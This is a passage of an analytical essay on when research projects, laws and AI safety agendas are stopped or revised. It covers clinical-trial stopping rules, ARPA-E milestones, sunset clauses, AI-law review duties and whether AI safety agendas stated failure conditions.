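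A time stamp is weaker evidence in AI research, however, because it is easier to try out an experiment in secret. A psychologist has to recruit and pay participants, but an AI researcher can test a public model a hundred times in an afternoon, register the version of the experiment that worked and run it once more. The plan would be older than the published data but would not be a real prediction. Researchers can rule this out by registering a plan before they have access to the models, as the interpretability group does when it fixes its criterion before the outside team hands over the eighty models.

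## How do funders and companies stop research projects?

Researchers who preregister a study set out beforehand how they will run it. In medical trials, which have more exact stopping rules than any other field, they often also specify when they will stop early, because some patients may be getting the worse treatment and could die if the trial ran to its planned end. Trialists schedule interim analyses, in which somebody examines the results so far, and write down beforehand what result would end the trial.

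### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Every extra look at a trial's data raises the risk of a false positive. One test at the end carries the usual 5 per cent risk, but if the researchers also test the drug halfway through and stop as soon as a result is significant, the risk rises to about 8 per cent. With five evenly spaced looks it is 14 per cent, and with ten it is 19 per cent. The risk rises more slowly than it would with separate experiments because each look includes the data from earlier looks.

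In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed stopping boundaries that keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5 per cent by making it very hard to stop early. Suppose a trial gives 500 patients a drug and 500 a placebo. Half of patients normally recover, and the trialists hope the drug will raise that to 60 per cent. They plan to check the results halfway through and at the end. Under the O'Brien–Fleming rule, the drug group needs at least 32 more recoveries than the placebo group at either check. That is a gap of 12.8 percentage points halfway through, when each group has 250 patients, and 6.4 points at the end. The p-value must be below about 0.005 at the first check and 0.048 at the second, so the final test is almost as easy to pass as it would be without the early check.

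The same look can show that a trial is unlikely to succeed. Conditional power is the probability that the final result will be significant, given the data so far and an assumption about the remaining patients. Suppose that halfway through, 130 patients have recovered on the drug and 125 on the placebo. The drug's lead of 5 must grow by another 27 for the result to be significant. If the remaining patients respond as the first ones did, the lead will grow by about 5, and the conditional power is roughly 3 per cent. If the drug is as good as the trialists hoped, the lead will grow by about 25, and the conditional power is roughly 45 per cent.

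Many trials stop for futility when conditional power falls below 10 or 20 per cent. In this example, the trial would stop under the first assumption and continue under the second, so the rule has to specify the assumption as well as the cut-off. The same problem arises with research agendas. A team that has missed a milestone will usually argue that next year will go according to the original plan, while a sceptic will expect it to go like last year. A criterion could specify in advance which forecast the judge will use.

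The people running a large trial usually don't apply these rules themselves. A data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians sees the results for each group, but the investigators do not. The committee makes a recommendation, and the sponsor formally decides. Statisticians often design futility boundaries so that the committee can ignore one without raising the risk of a false positive. Such a boundary is closer to a revision trigger than to a kill criterion.

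Stopping a trial early because a drug looks effective tends to overestimate the drug's benefit, even when stopping is the right decision. In the example, suppose the drug's true advantage is 10 points. The trial has about a 28 per cent chance of stopping halfway, but it can do so only if the observed advantage is at least 12.8 points. The average observed advantage in trials that stop there is about 15 points, because they stop only when chance has pushed the observed advantage above the true one.

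Real trials show the same pattern. In 2010 Dirk Bassler and colleagues compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 completed trials on the same 63 medical questions. If the completed trials showed a 20 per cent reduction in the risk of a bad outcome, the stopped ones would typically show a reduction of about 43 per cent. The gap was largest in small trials. Part of it comes from the comparison itself, because removing trials that overestimated the benefit by chance leaves completed trials that slightly underestimate it on average.

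A funder that drops agendas after their first bad result will also, on average, underrate the ones it dropped. That is a reason to keep records of dropped agendas and to let someone reopen them.

### DARPA's exams

Agencies that fund risky technology rely on milestones because nobody can calculate a boundary for a new kind of battery or rocket. One such agency is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. George Heilmeier, its director from 1975 to 1977, wrote eight questions for anyone proposing a programme, and DARPA still uses them. The first seven questions in DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* cover what the researchers are trying to do, how people do it today, what is new in the approach, who cares, the risks, the cost and the time needed. The last is what mid-term and final "exams" will check for success.

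Good answers to the questions include something to observe, a date and perhaps a threshold. But the questions don't cover who will judge the results or what will happen if the project fails. DARPA has applied go/no-go milestones, which a project must meet to continue, more strictly in some decades and programmes than in others. Other funders have copied DARPA's general model, including ARIA, the British agency behind the Safeguarded AI programme.

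Technical tests can miss a reason to stop a project. DARPA spent five years on DRACO, a project to build a nuclear engine for spacecraft. According to Breaking Defense's *DARPA’s DRACO nuclear propulsion project ROARs no more*, a senior official explained that the benefits no longer justified the costs, and that the agency had conceived the project before a steep fall in launch costs. Even an engine that passed every technical test might not have been worth building. Criteria for stopping a project therefore need to cover whether its result is still needed, as well as how the project itself is performing.

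### What ARPA-E does with missed milestones

The best records of how a funder uses milestones come from ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's smaller version of DARPA. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) draws on internal data from the agency's first six years. The average award was $2.3 million. Before work began, each team agreed technical milestones with a programme director, an expert hired for about three years. They then met every quarter, and the director rated the project green if it was on track, yellow if it had missed milestones but could recover, and red if it had missed a go/no-go milestone and might not recover. By law, directors must recommend restructuring or ending projects where necessary.

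Directors rated projects green in 55 per cent of quarters, yellow in 38 per cent and red in 7 per cent, so projects were behind on their milestones almost half the time. But the agency ended only 25 of 440 completed projects early, or just under 6 per cent. About 39 per cent of projects had at least one red quarter. If the same share applies to the completed projects, the agency stopped roughly one in seven of those with a red quarter.

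The usual response to trouble was to change the plan. At least 45 per cent of projects had a milestone added or deleted. The true share with changes is probably higher, because the database did not reliably record new targets or due dates for existing milestones. Budgets grew by $0.2 million on average, and projects ran half a year longer than planned. When a team missed a milestone, the director tried to find out why. If the target had been too ambitious, the director and the team might lower it, postpone it or drop it. If a team met its targets too easily, the director might raise the later ones.

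ARPA-E had no fixed rule such as "stop after two red quarters", and the National Academies defended the lack of one. A project might be rated red because its lead scientist was ill for a few months, and some projects recovered after several red quarters in a row and ran to the end. A red project had a 34 per cent chance of moving up to yellow or green the next quarter.

That figure is hard to interpret, however. A project can leave red because the work improved or because the director made the milestones easier, and the agency did not systematically record why it changed them. This is ARPA-E's weakest point on the tests for telling a legitimate revision from goalpost-moving. Someone outside the research team took part in each change, which counts in its favour. But many changes came after the team had missed a target, and without a record nobody can check whether the same reasons would have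 applied if the team had met the target. The agency could easily have recorded a one-line explanation for each change.

Goldstein and Kearney (2020), the consultants who supplied the data, later found in *Know when to fold ‘em* that staff often altered projects, especially their timelines, and did so more in response to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects whose budget or timeline the agency had cut were less likely to produce short-term outputs than uncut projects of similar final size. The comparison accounts for size because a smaller project would be expected to produce less anyway. The result suggests that directors were cutting weaker projects, though the cuts themselves may also have disrupted the work. The study can't show how many of the 25 terminated projects would have succeeded, because nobody funded them to the end.

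Goldstein and Kearney argue that this kind of management allows a public funder to take bigger risks at the start. ARPA-E did take such risks. About half of its projects would not have been funded if it had ranked applications only by reviewers' scores, and among applications with the same average score, directors tended to prefer those on which reviewers disagreed. But a low rate of termination could mean either that directors rescued projects that deserved it or that they found it easier to adjust a plan than to end one.

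ARPA-E's funding method also made projects harder to stop. Congress could cut the agency's budget to nothing in any year, so the agency set aside the full cost of each project at the start, often for three years. When a team missed a milestone, the money was already committed, and a director had to act to stop the project. Strict stopping rules may also be wrong for the exploratory research that ARPA-E funds alongside improvements to known technology. The National Academies cite the economist Gustavo Manso, who shares Adner and Levinthal's doubts about using such rules for exploratory work.

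Laboratory studies suggest that new decision-makers find it easier to stop a project, and the records also offer a rare field test of this idea. Seventy per cent of the projects changed programme director at least once. The consultants found no significant link between a change of director and early termination after allowing for the type of organisation, the size of the award and the planned length. With only 25 terminations, they could easily have missed a moderate effect, but new directors did not routinely end the projects they inherited.

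### AstraZeneca's reform

Drug companies end most of their projects, and they lose a great deal of money when they end them late. Around 2010 AstraZeneca was among the least productive large drug companies, and its head of early research, Mene Pangalos, blamed its milestones. Pharmaphorum's *AstraZeneca now led by science, not commercial milestones, says R&D head* reports that the company had rewarded scientists for the number of molecules they put into development. Everybody was meeting the milestones, but about half of the molecules were back-ups for others, and the company became one of the leaders in starting clinical tests but one of the worst at launching drugs.

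In 2011 AstraZeneca began to organise its decisions around five questions, known as the 5Rs. It asked whether a drug acts on the right target in the body, reaches the right tissue, is safe enough and has commercial potential, and whether the researchers have chosen the right patients. The company also tried to reward what Pangalos called "truth seeking behaviour", which meant asking scientists whether they believed a drug would work. The 5Rs direct attention to the reasons earlier drugs failed, but they are not a full kill criterion because they have no common threshold or date.

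Between 2005 and 2010, 4 per cent of the company's drug candidates made it from nomination to the end of Phase III, the last large trials before approval. For 2012 to 2016, the figure was 19 per cent. Few drugs get that far in five years, so the 19 per cent figure, which comes from the company's own staff, presumably combines the success rates of different drugs at different stages.

An industry-wide improvement could explain part of the nearly fivefold rise in AstraZeneca's success rate, but neither of the two sources here suggests a gain large enough to explain all of it. Pammolli, Righetto and colleagues (2020), in *The endless frontier*, studied more than 50,000 drug projects and found that failure rates fell at every stage in 2010–2013 compared with the previous decade, although the fall in Phase III was not statistically significant. Early-stage failures fell significantly in cancer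 research, so a company's mix of diseases could also affect its record. Endpoints News' *AstraZeneca’s outgoing R&D chief Mene Pangalos reflects on a 14-year R&D turnaround* reports that the industry average fell from 6 to 4 per cent while AstraZeneca's rate rose. The two sources measure success differently, since Pammolli and colleagues count a project as successful at a given stage if it reaches the next one within four years.

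The choice of projects is a more serious rival explanation for the rise in AstraZeneca's success rate. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) points out that the data cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug, and that new biology would be a better test. A company can raise its success rate by choosing easier projects. AstraZeneca also made many changes at once. *Six decades of evidence*, by Filipova, Fox and colleagues (2026), lists changes in target validation, dosing models, biomarkers, patient selection, safety assessment and laboratory models of human tissue. They are critics of animal testing who want to show that the reform does not vindicate animal testing, but their point applies to stopping decisions too. In 2012 a new chief executive began narrowing the company's research further. Nobody can say how much of the rise came from dropping weak drugs sooner and how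 much from having better ones.

A success rate also leaves out false stops, because a good drug that a company drops early never counts as a failure. AstraZeneca nearly made this mistake with olaparib, a cancer drug it had written off. Its scientists insisted on another look after finding that the drug could help patients whose cancers carry a BRCA mutation, and regulators approved it for ovarian cancer in 2014. PharmaTimes' *What goes up…* raises the worry that stricter targeting leaves less room for lucky discoveries, citing a 2012 estimate that chance played some part in 24 per cent of the drugs then on the market.

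### A price target and a field trial

X, the research laboratory Google founded, provides a clearer example of a preset target. Its Project Foghorn tried to make fuel from carbon and hydrogen in seawater. Making the fuel would take up as much carbon as burning it released, so it could replace gasoline without adding to global warming. X's *The Foghorn Collection* says that the chemistry had to work and the fuel had to compete with gasoline on cost. At the start, the team set a target of $8 for the equivalent of a gallon, with a path to $5 within five years.

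In 2014 a prototype turned seawater into methanol, which showed that the chemistry worked. The team then estimated, from the cost of building and running a full-sized plant, that the fuel would cost $8 to $16 a gallon. The bottom of that range met the first target, so the team could have argued for continuing, but the $5 figure made that argument difficult. The team ended the project without waiting five years to see whether the price would fall.

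Kathy Hannun, who led Foghorn, later wrote about her disappointment and about walking away from sunk costs. According to X (2021), she moved on to a geothermal heating project at the laboratory, which became the independent company Dandelion Energy. The team published its research and analysis so that others could take up the idea if conditions changed, for instance if hydrogen became cheaper. Foghorn shows that a preset number can work, but it is little evidence of how often such numbers work. Companies choose which closures to publicise, and a laboratory that wants a reputation for ending projects quickly has a reason to publicise this one.

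The charity Evidence Action had a result that was harder to interpret. Its programme No Lean Season lent poor rural households in Bangladesh enough for a bus fare, so that one member could look for work elsewhere in the months before the rice harvest, when food is short. In an experiment that began in 2008, an incentive of $8.50 led 22 per cent of households to send a migrant, and the migrants' families consumed more. GiveWell, which recommends charities based on the strength of their evidence, named No Lean Season a top charity in 2017.

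Evidence Action was also testing the programme in a randomised trial at a much larger scale. The results, available in 2018, showed no increase in migration. GiveWell removed the programme from its list that November, and Evidence Action stopped seeking money for it. The charity adjusted the programme and tested it again, then announced in June 2019 that it would close the programme. By then it had stopped working with the local organisation that delivered the loans, so continuing would have required building a new operation.

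Evidence Action had committed in advance to a trial at scale. Migration was the obvious thing to measure, because the loans were meant to raise incomes by helping people travel to find work. But the charity does not appear to have named a figure below which it would close the programme, so the bad result led to a revision and one more attempt before the decision.

Evidence Action stopped its migration loan programme, but the idea behind it may still be sound. Later research by economists involved in the trial suggested that loan officers had steered the money towards people who would have travelled anyway. If so, the trial's result would not count against the core claim that small loans help people migrate. Evidence Action still had reason enough to spend its money elsewhere, because it had several programmes with stronger evidence.

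### Who judged, and where people went

| Case | What was fixed in advance | Who judged | What people could do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | The dates of the looks and the boundaries | An outside committee, which advises the sponsor | Investigators usually keep their hospital or university posts |
| ARPA-E | Milestones, open to change every quarter | A programme director on a three-year term | University teams have other work, but a start-up may not |
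| AstraZeneca | Five questions for every project | The company's own scientists and managers | Other drug projects, although the company was also cutting back |
| Project Foghorn | A price per gallon | The team and its leader | The leader started another project in the same laboratory |
| No Lean Season | A large trial | Researchers measured the effect, and the charity decided | The charity had other programmes to run |

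Stopping a project does not seem to require an independent judge. Foghorn's team closed its own project, and Evidence Action closed a programme that had recently been among the most highly recommended in the world. Having an outsider decide is not sufficient either. ARPA-E's directors ended few projects, even though their jobs did not depend on any one of them. However, many had designed the programme a project belonged to or had chosen the project despite reviewers' doubts, and they worked closely with the teams every quarter. A trial's monitoring committee has no such ties.

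Both closures also depended on a result that was hard to explain away. Foghorn's price was several dollars too high, and the charity's loans did not lead people to migrate. Both organisations outlived the project. Hannun's career continued after X ended Foghorn, and a charity that runs several programmes can survive closing one. A small institute built around a single research agenda has no other programme to fall back on, so staff deciding whether to drop the agenda would also be deciding whether to keep their own jobs.

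This makes the consequence part of a criterion more important than it first appears. The interpretability group's promise to move its staff to other work within six months of losing its contest also makes the contest easier to judge honestly. But the value of that promise depends on the quality of the other work. A funder could strengthen it by guaranteeing salaries for a year after a stop, on the condition that the team publishes what it learned. Physics Today's *Threatened energy research program gets high marks* reports that the National Academies committee made a related recommendation to ARPA-E, urging it to compile the lessons of all its projects, including those it had terminated.

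## Do sunset and review clauses make governments revise their laws?

Politicians have to act to keep a law or agency that has a sunset clause, whereas ARPA-E's directors had to act to stop a project. The need to act can by itself determine whether the law or agency survives.

In most American states, a bill needs the approval of two legislative chambers and the governor. Suppose each of the three has an 80 per cent chance of wanting to keep an agency, independently of the others. Without a sunset clause, the agency closes only if all three want to abolish it, so it has a 99 per cent chance of surviving. With a sunset clause, it survives only if all three want to keep it, so the chance falls to 51 per cent. In practice, politicians influence one another, which makes the difference smaller, and legislatures can sometimes override a governor. Even so, a sunset clause gives each of the three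 some power to close an agency that the other two want to keep.

### From Colorado to Texas

Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976. *The Status of Sunset in the States* (1982), by the campaign group Common Cause, counted 35 states with such laws. By then, states had ended 271 boards and agencies and reorganised or merged many others. Enthusiasm faded by the 1990s, and several states repealed their laws or replaced them with performance audits.

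Texas has used sunset reviews since 1977. According to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025), 134 state bodies are due for review over the next 12 years, and the legislature typically renews an agency for 12 years. The agency under review first writes a self-evaluation. The commission's staff then investigate and publish a report. The commission, which consists of ten legislators and two members of the public, holds a hearing and votes on what to recommend. If the legislature doesn't pass a bill to continue the agency, the agency has up to a year to close down.

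The reviewers ask whether the agency has met its goals, whether it duplicates another agency's work and whether it could protect the public with fewer restrictions. The law sets a date, who will judge the agency and the consequence, but no particular score on these questions means that an agency should close.

The commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* reports 603 reviews since 1977. The legislature abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright, equivalent to 7 per cent of the reviews, and abolished another 54 but merged them or moved their functions elsewhere. In 2025, for example, the legislature let the Texas Lottery Commission lapse after reviewers found it passive, but moved the lottery to the state's licensing department.

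Changes to surviving agencies are much more common. Since 2001, 80 per cent of the commission's recommendations to the legislature have become law. One review led Texas, whose alcohol laws had barely changed since 1935, to cut its types of alcohol licence and permit from 75 to 36. The commission is reporting on its own work, and legislators might have made some of these changes anyway. Still, the Texas expiry date seems to work mainly by prompting revision, because it forces busy legislators to consider a detailed list of changes they could otherwise ignore.

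### Do sunset laws lead to less regulation?

Sobel and Dove (2012), in *State Regulatory Review*, compared the 50 states on six measures of regulation, including a *Forbes* ranking of regulatory climate, spending on enforcement and the number of new rules. They used regression to try to separate the effect of sunset provisions from the effects of other review procedures. States with sunset provisions had less regulation on all six measures. These states ranked about nine places better in *Forbes* and issued fewer new rules per resident, a difference of about a quarter of the rate the model predicts for a state with none of the procedures.

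The result for new rules is uncertain. Sobel and Dove had rule counts for only 28 states and used 15 variables to explain them. When they counted total rules instead of rules per resident, and controlled for population, the difference was no longer statistically significant. They also compared states with one another instead of following each state before and after it adopted a sunset law. Voters who dislike regulation may elect legislators who both pass sunset laws and approve fewer rules. Sobel and Dove argue that heavy regulation did not cause states to adopt the laws, since that would have produced the opposite pattern, but this doesn't rule out a common cause.

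Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt followed states over time in *An Iridescent Sunset*, published in the *Journal of Regulatory Economics* in 2025. According to the Cicero Institute's *Do Sunset Laws Actually Work?*, they used data from 1963 to 2022 and distinguished three kinds of sunset law. Agency-based laws set an expiry date for agencies, rule-based laws set one for individual regulations, and executive-led sunsets come from the executive branch. Their main method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in a state's economy after it adopts a sunset law with the change over the same years in states without one.

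The study's estimates are very large. In a summary for the Archbridge Institute, Quandt reports that adoption raised output per person by an average of 27 per cent, or about $9,000, within ten years. The description that Quandt and Jones (2026) deposited with their data gives 59.8 per cent, or $14,000. Even the lower figure means about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth a year for a decade, which would more than double the usual American rate. Reviewing state agencies seems unlikely to have such a large effect. Quandt acknowledges that the average shrinks meaningfully when the study leaves out states without a good match, and that some groups of states show small or negative effects.

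Jones and Quandt also built a "synthetic" version of individual states, a weighted blend of other states that had followed a similar economic path before the law. Only Tennessee showed a robust effect, a gain of about $3,000 per person. The Cicero Institute credits the strictness of Tennessee's law, under which new rules expire within a year unless the legislature renews them. But Sobel and Dove cite evidence that the legislature renewed nearly all of them in the 1990s and let only one lapse from 2005 to 2010. If the law did make Tennessee richer, the expiry of rules can't be the main reason. Agencies may have written better rules because they expected to defend them, but neither study tested this. The two studies also date the law differently, to 1982 and 1991, which matters because the synthetic method compares the years before and after adoption.

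Both studies come from people with a stake in the argument. Sobel and Dove wrote for the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, and Quandt is chief economist at the Cicero Institute, which campaigns for state policies to "restore liberty". This affects what they count as success, though it doesn't make their calculations wrong. In a count of rules, a state that lets a useful safety rule lapse scores as well as one that removes a pointless rule. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, observes that governments use sunset clauses more to limit the number of regulations than to check whether they work. Of its 38 members, 21 don't assess whether existing regulations achieve their objectives when evaluating them.

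### Why renewal becomes routine

*Effectiveness of sunset legislation and review clauses* (Wegrich, Shergold and colleagues, 2005), a study of nine countries and the EU for Germany's Bertelsmann Foundation, found that these clauses had done little to reduce regulatory burdens. A sunset clause is meant to make a regulation's supporters prove that it is still needed. Those supporters are usually the ministry, specialist agency and interest groups that originally backed it. They know the subject best, and they know from the expiry date when to start lobbying. Officials who want to cut regulation have no comparable allies.

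The supporters also tend to set the terms of the evaluation. Reviewers of a workplace safety rule usually ask whether it protects workers, but seldom what it costs employers. Wegrich and colleagues therefore want every review to cover costs. Specialists reviewing an AI safety agenda could make the same omission if they asked whether the research had advanced but not what else the money could have paid for.

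However, temporary laws are not always renewed. In *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, the legal scholar Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov summarises his study of temporary laws in the Israeli parliament, the Knesset. These laws grew from 3.49 per cent of all legislation in the first Knesset to 15.41 per cent in the nineteenth. Most of those he studied had expired, but his findings challenge the idea that legislators use them as experiments. A law can expire because it is no longer needed, without anyone finding out whether it worked.

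The Westminster Foundation for Democracy concludes that sunset clauses are an effective safeguard only if they are well drafted and come with a substantive review. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some American emergency measures had a fixed end date, while others lasted as long as "the national emergency", which left the government to judge when they should end. Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 required the House of Commons to vote every six months on whether to continue its temporary provisions, but members could only keep or reject them all together.

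### Expiry dates as bargaining tools

An expiry date also gives politicians leverage in disputes unrelated to the expiring law. In 2017 the Texas Medical Board and several other agencies were due for renewal. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who presided over the state Senate, wanted limits on property taxes and a law restricting which bathrooms transgender people could use. According to The Texas Tribune's *Here's everything you need to know about the must-pass "sunset" bills* (2017), he threatened to hold up legislation to force a special session if he didn't get them. The renewal bills died, and the governor had to call legislators back. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the House then voted unanimously for bills to keep the agencies. The bathroom bill failed.

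Expiry dates can also make a law look cheaper than it turns out to be. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, describe the American tax cuts of 2017, many of which were due to end in 2025. The cuts were projected to cost $1.5 trillion over ten years with those dates and $2.2 trillion without them. Critics predicted at the time that Congress would renew the cuts, and in 2025 it made most of the expiring cuts for individuals permanent.

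Supporters of sunset clauses also hope the clauses encourage compromise, since opponents of a law know they will get a second chance to defeat it. Underhill and Ayres tested this on 1,639 American adults, who each read about a proposed health law. Some versions had no expiry date, some had a fixed one, and in others expiry depended on an evaluation. The clauses did not increase support overall. They made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones. Legislators may react differently, but the experiment gives little reason to think that tying expiry to evidence makes a law much easier to pass.

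### What happens to the EU's reviews

European lawmakers use review clauses more often than sunset clauses. A review clause requires an evaluation but lets the law continue. For its 2018 report *Ex-post review of EU legislation*, the European Court of Auditors examined four departments of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Of 34 recent laws, 32 had a review clause. But the Commission had completed 69 of 85 reviews late and rarely explained why. The average delay across the sample was just over a year.

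The clauses were often vague about what kind of review they required. Weber, Edwards and Huber (2017), in *EU Review Clauses in Need of Review?*, also note that some combined terms such as "review" and "report". A report on whether countries have adopted a law is much less work than an evaluation of whether the law achieves anything.

Completed reviews usually set out next steps, but the two bodies that pass EU laws seldom responded quickly. The European Parliament reacted to 17 of 77 reports within six months, and the Council, which represents national governments, reacted to 27. Some findings reached lawmakers later, and the Commission based 27 of the 32 legislative initiatives in its 2017 programme on earlier reviews.

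Another finding went unused before the "Dieselgate" scandal. In a November 2013 review, the Commission acknowledged that laboratory tests might understate how much cars polluted on real roads. Nobody had a duty to act on this finding, and two months later the Commission published its assessment of a proposed law on vehicle emissions without taking it into account. In September 2015, it emerged that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to cheat in such tests.

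### Planned adaptation on the Thames

Fixed review dates also work badly when nobody knows how fast conditions will change. In planned adaptation, policymakers build revision into the policy. They choose measurements, called signposts, that show whether the policy's assumptions still hold, and state which readings will reopen a decision.

The best-known example is Thames Estuary 2100, a plan that England's Environment Agency published in 2012 to protect London and the estuary from flooding until the end of the century. London relies on river walls and the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates that has held back high tides since the early 1980s. The planners did not know whether the sea would rise by less than a metre by 2100 or by more than two. Building for the worst case immediately could waste billions of pounds, but building for the average could leave the city exposed. So they planned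 several sequences of works, from higher walls to a new barrier, and postponed the most expensive choice.

The agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, river flows and the condition of the defences, and carries out a full review every ten years. Planners estimate when the existing defences will no longer be enough, then subtract the time needed to plan and build new ones to get the deadline for a decision. If London needs a new barrier by 2070 and it would take 30 years to plan and build, the government must decide by 2040. If the sea rises faster and London needs the barrier by 2060, the deadline moves to 2030.

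The first full review of the Thames Estuary 2100 plan led to an updated plan in 2023. The update moved the deadline for raising the walls upstream of the Thames Barrier, including those through central London, from 2065 to 2050. Higher walls let the barrier close less often, and it had closed 50 times in the winter of 2013–14 alone. The scheduled review made an existing commitment stricter, although the authorities still have to pay for the work and carry it out.

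The planners had some advantages that AI regulators lack. Tide gauge readings are hard to dispute, and the sea rises by millimetres a year. A regulator that takes two years to change a rule needs a signpost that gives two years' warning, but AI abilities can change a great deal in that time.

### Revision duties in AI law

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. The law does not forbid them from weakening their frameworks, but they must publish any materially changed version and their reasons within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and since amended to resemble California's law, also requires annual reviews.

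The EU's AI Act has broader review clauses. Companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps them show they comply with the act, must also reassess their safety frameworks every year, or sooner if something happens that could make a framework inadequate. They must record how and why they change a framework. The table shows the main duties, with the EU dates that lawmakers set in 2024.

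| Instrument | Who reviews | What they review | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Large developers | Their own safety frameworks | At least once a year |
| SB 53 | California's Department of Technology | The definitions of the models and developers covered | By 1 January 2027, then every year |
| RAISE Act | Large developers | Their own safety frameworks | Every year, under a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
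| EU AI Act | European Commission | The lists of high-risk uses and banned practices | Every year |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | The act as a whole | By 2 August 2029, then every four years |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that signed | Their own safety frameworks | At least every 12 months |

All of these rules stay in force if the reviewer does nothing. The Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions, and the Commission cannot change most of the act without the Parliament and the Council. As of early December 2026, none of the government reviews appears to have changed a binding rule, and California's first review is not yet due. Developers have revised their own frameworks, but many had promised to do so before any law required it.

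EU lawmakers amended the AI Act in 2026 through ordinary legislation. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the amendments the first since the act's adoption. They postpone the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator. Systems built into regulated products, such as machinery, have until August 2028. The amendments also ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Parliament and the Council added those bans while negotiating over the Commission's proposal, so the bans did not come from the annual review of banned practices either.

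The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules would have applied to many systems, as one would expect if lawmakers were moving the goalposts. Its disclosure and approval were better, because elected lawmakers debated it in public for months. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies would use to comply were late, which is a good reason whether or not one supports the rules. But lawmakers also wanted to reduce the burden on business, a reason they could have given at any time.

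The Commission's original proposal was closer to planned adaptation. The high-risk rules would have taken effect a set time after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with a final deadline in case that never happened. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, which are easier for companies to plan around but could again come before the standards are ready. Companies that paid to prepare for August 2026 have learned that waiting would have been cheaper, so some may doubt that the new dates will hold.

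## Have AI safety research agendas said when they would be dropped?

Researchers who launch an AI safety agenda seldom give outsiders anything as definite to check as the date in a law's sunset or review clause. Of the six well-documented agendas in the table, four started with some condition relevant to whether the work should continue, but none specified a measurable result that would end it.

| Agenda | The bet | Condition stated in advance | What happened | In 2026 |
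|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental interpretability, July 2023 | Much of a neural network's structure forms in distinct stages of training, which researchers can study one by one | Four ways the idea could fail, and a first verdict after six months | The founders judged the idea sound in February 2024 and expanded the work | Continuing |
| Anthropic's safety research, March 2023 | A mix of methods will help unless the problem is practically unsolvable | The company would "sound the alarm" if safety looked unachievable | The company adopted a policy with capability thresholds and kept building models | Continuing |
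| OpenAI's Superalignment, July 2023 | AI systems can do much of the research needed to control smarter ones | Solve the main technical problems in four years | Both leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 | Ended |
| Safeguarded AI, 2024, run by the British agency ARIA | AI can help prove mathematically that another AI system is safe enough to use | Three sceptical claims to disprove, with money released in phases | The agency cancelled an £18 million grant in 2025 because AI had advanced faster than expected | Running until the end of 2027 with different aims |
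| Google DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders | Splitting a model's internal activity into simple features will show what it is doing | None published | A simpler method did better in tests, and the team cut the work back in 2025 | One tool among several |
| Technical research at MIRI, a non-profit in Berkeley | Mathematical theory can show how to build safe AI before anyone builds dangerous AI | None apparent | The leaders lost confidence in their main research by 2020 and turned to policy from mid-2023 | Mostly replaced by work towards an international halt |

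### Listing the ways to fail

The founders of developmental interpretability were the most explicit about how they could be wrong. Most interpretability researchers study networks after training, but this group wanted to study them during training, when they sometimes reorganise abruptly. The group calls these changes phase transitions and looks for them using singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics.

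The launch post, *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (2023), lists four ways the agenda could fail. Phase transitions might be too infrequent, with most structure forming gradually, or too frequent for researchers to pick out the important ones. They might be so large that researchers have to reinterpret the whole network after each one, or too isolated for researchers to understand the final network from them. The group planned six months of "sanity checks", after which it expected to know "whether developmental interpretability has legs" and would publish an update.

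That gave the agenda a date and a rough idea of what to observe, but no threshold. If a third of a network's important structures had turned out to form in phase transitions, supporters and critics could both have claimed to be right. The group was also its own judge, and it did not say what it would do after a bad result.

The update came in February 2024, about a month late. By then, members of the group had founded a research organisation, Timaeus, which reported that a complexity measure from the theory changed when the structure of a small network changed. In a language model with 3 million parameters, tiny by current standards, the measure revealed stages of learning that nobody had noticed. Some of these changes were slow when measured in training steps, so Timaeus began to call them "developmental stages". It did not expect all structure to form in such stages, but it thought enough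 did, and it declared the agenda's basic premises validated.

The new name matters because gradual change was one of the four ways to fail. Timaeus can fairly say that it had defined phase transitions from the start by the theory's mathematics, not by their speed, and had warned that the mathematical kind might differ from what people see in training. The failure it feared was gradual change with nothing to mark it, and the complexity measure supplied a marker. But the wider term makes the agenda harder to refute, since slow and sudden changes now both count in its favour. To its credit, Timaeus disclosed the new term, but it adopted the term after seeing the results and mentioned no outside approval.

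The update dealt mainly with whether the theory works in practice and whether stages exist, and did not go through the other three ways to fail one by one. It also included an appeal for funding, because Timaeus had only enough money to last until October, and it would have been hard to announce in the same post that the idea had failed.

Outsiders have since given the agenda some support. In its review of 2024, Timaeus reported that two machine learning conferences had accepted its papers and that its methods worked on models with billions of parameters. It had grown from four people with $145,000 to eight with about $2.5 million for the coming year. It also acknowledged that sound science would not by itself make AI safer, and aimed to show concrete safety improvements in leading models within 6 to 12 months. That is the more important test of a safety agenda, but Timaeus again did not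 say what it would do if it missed the goal.

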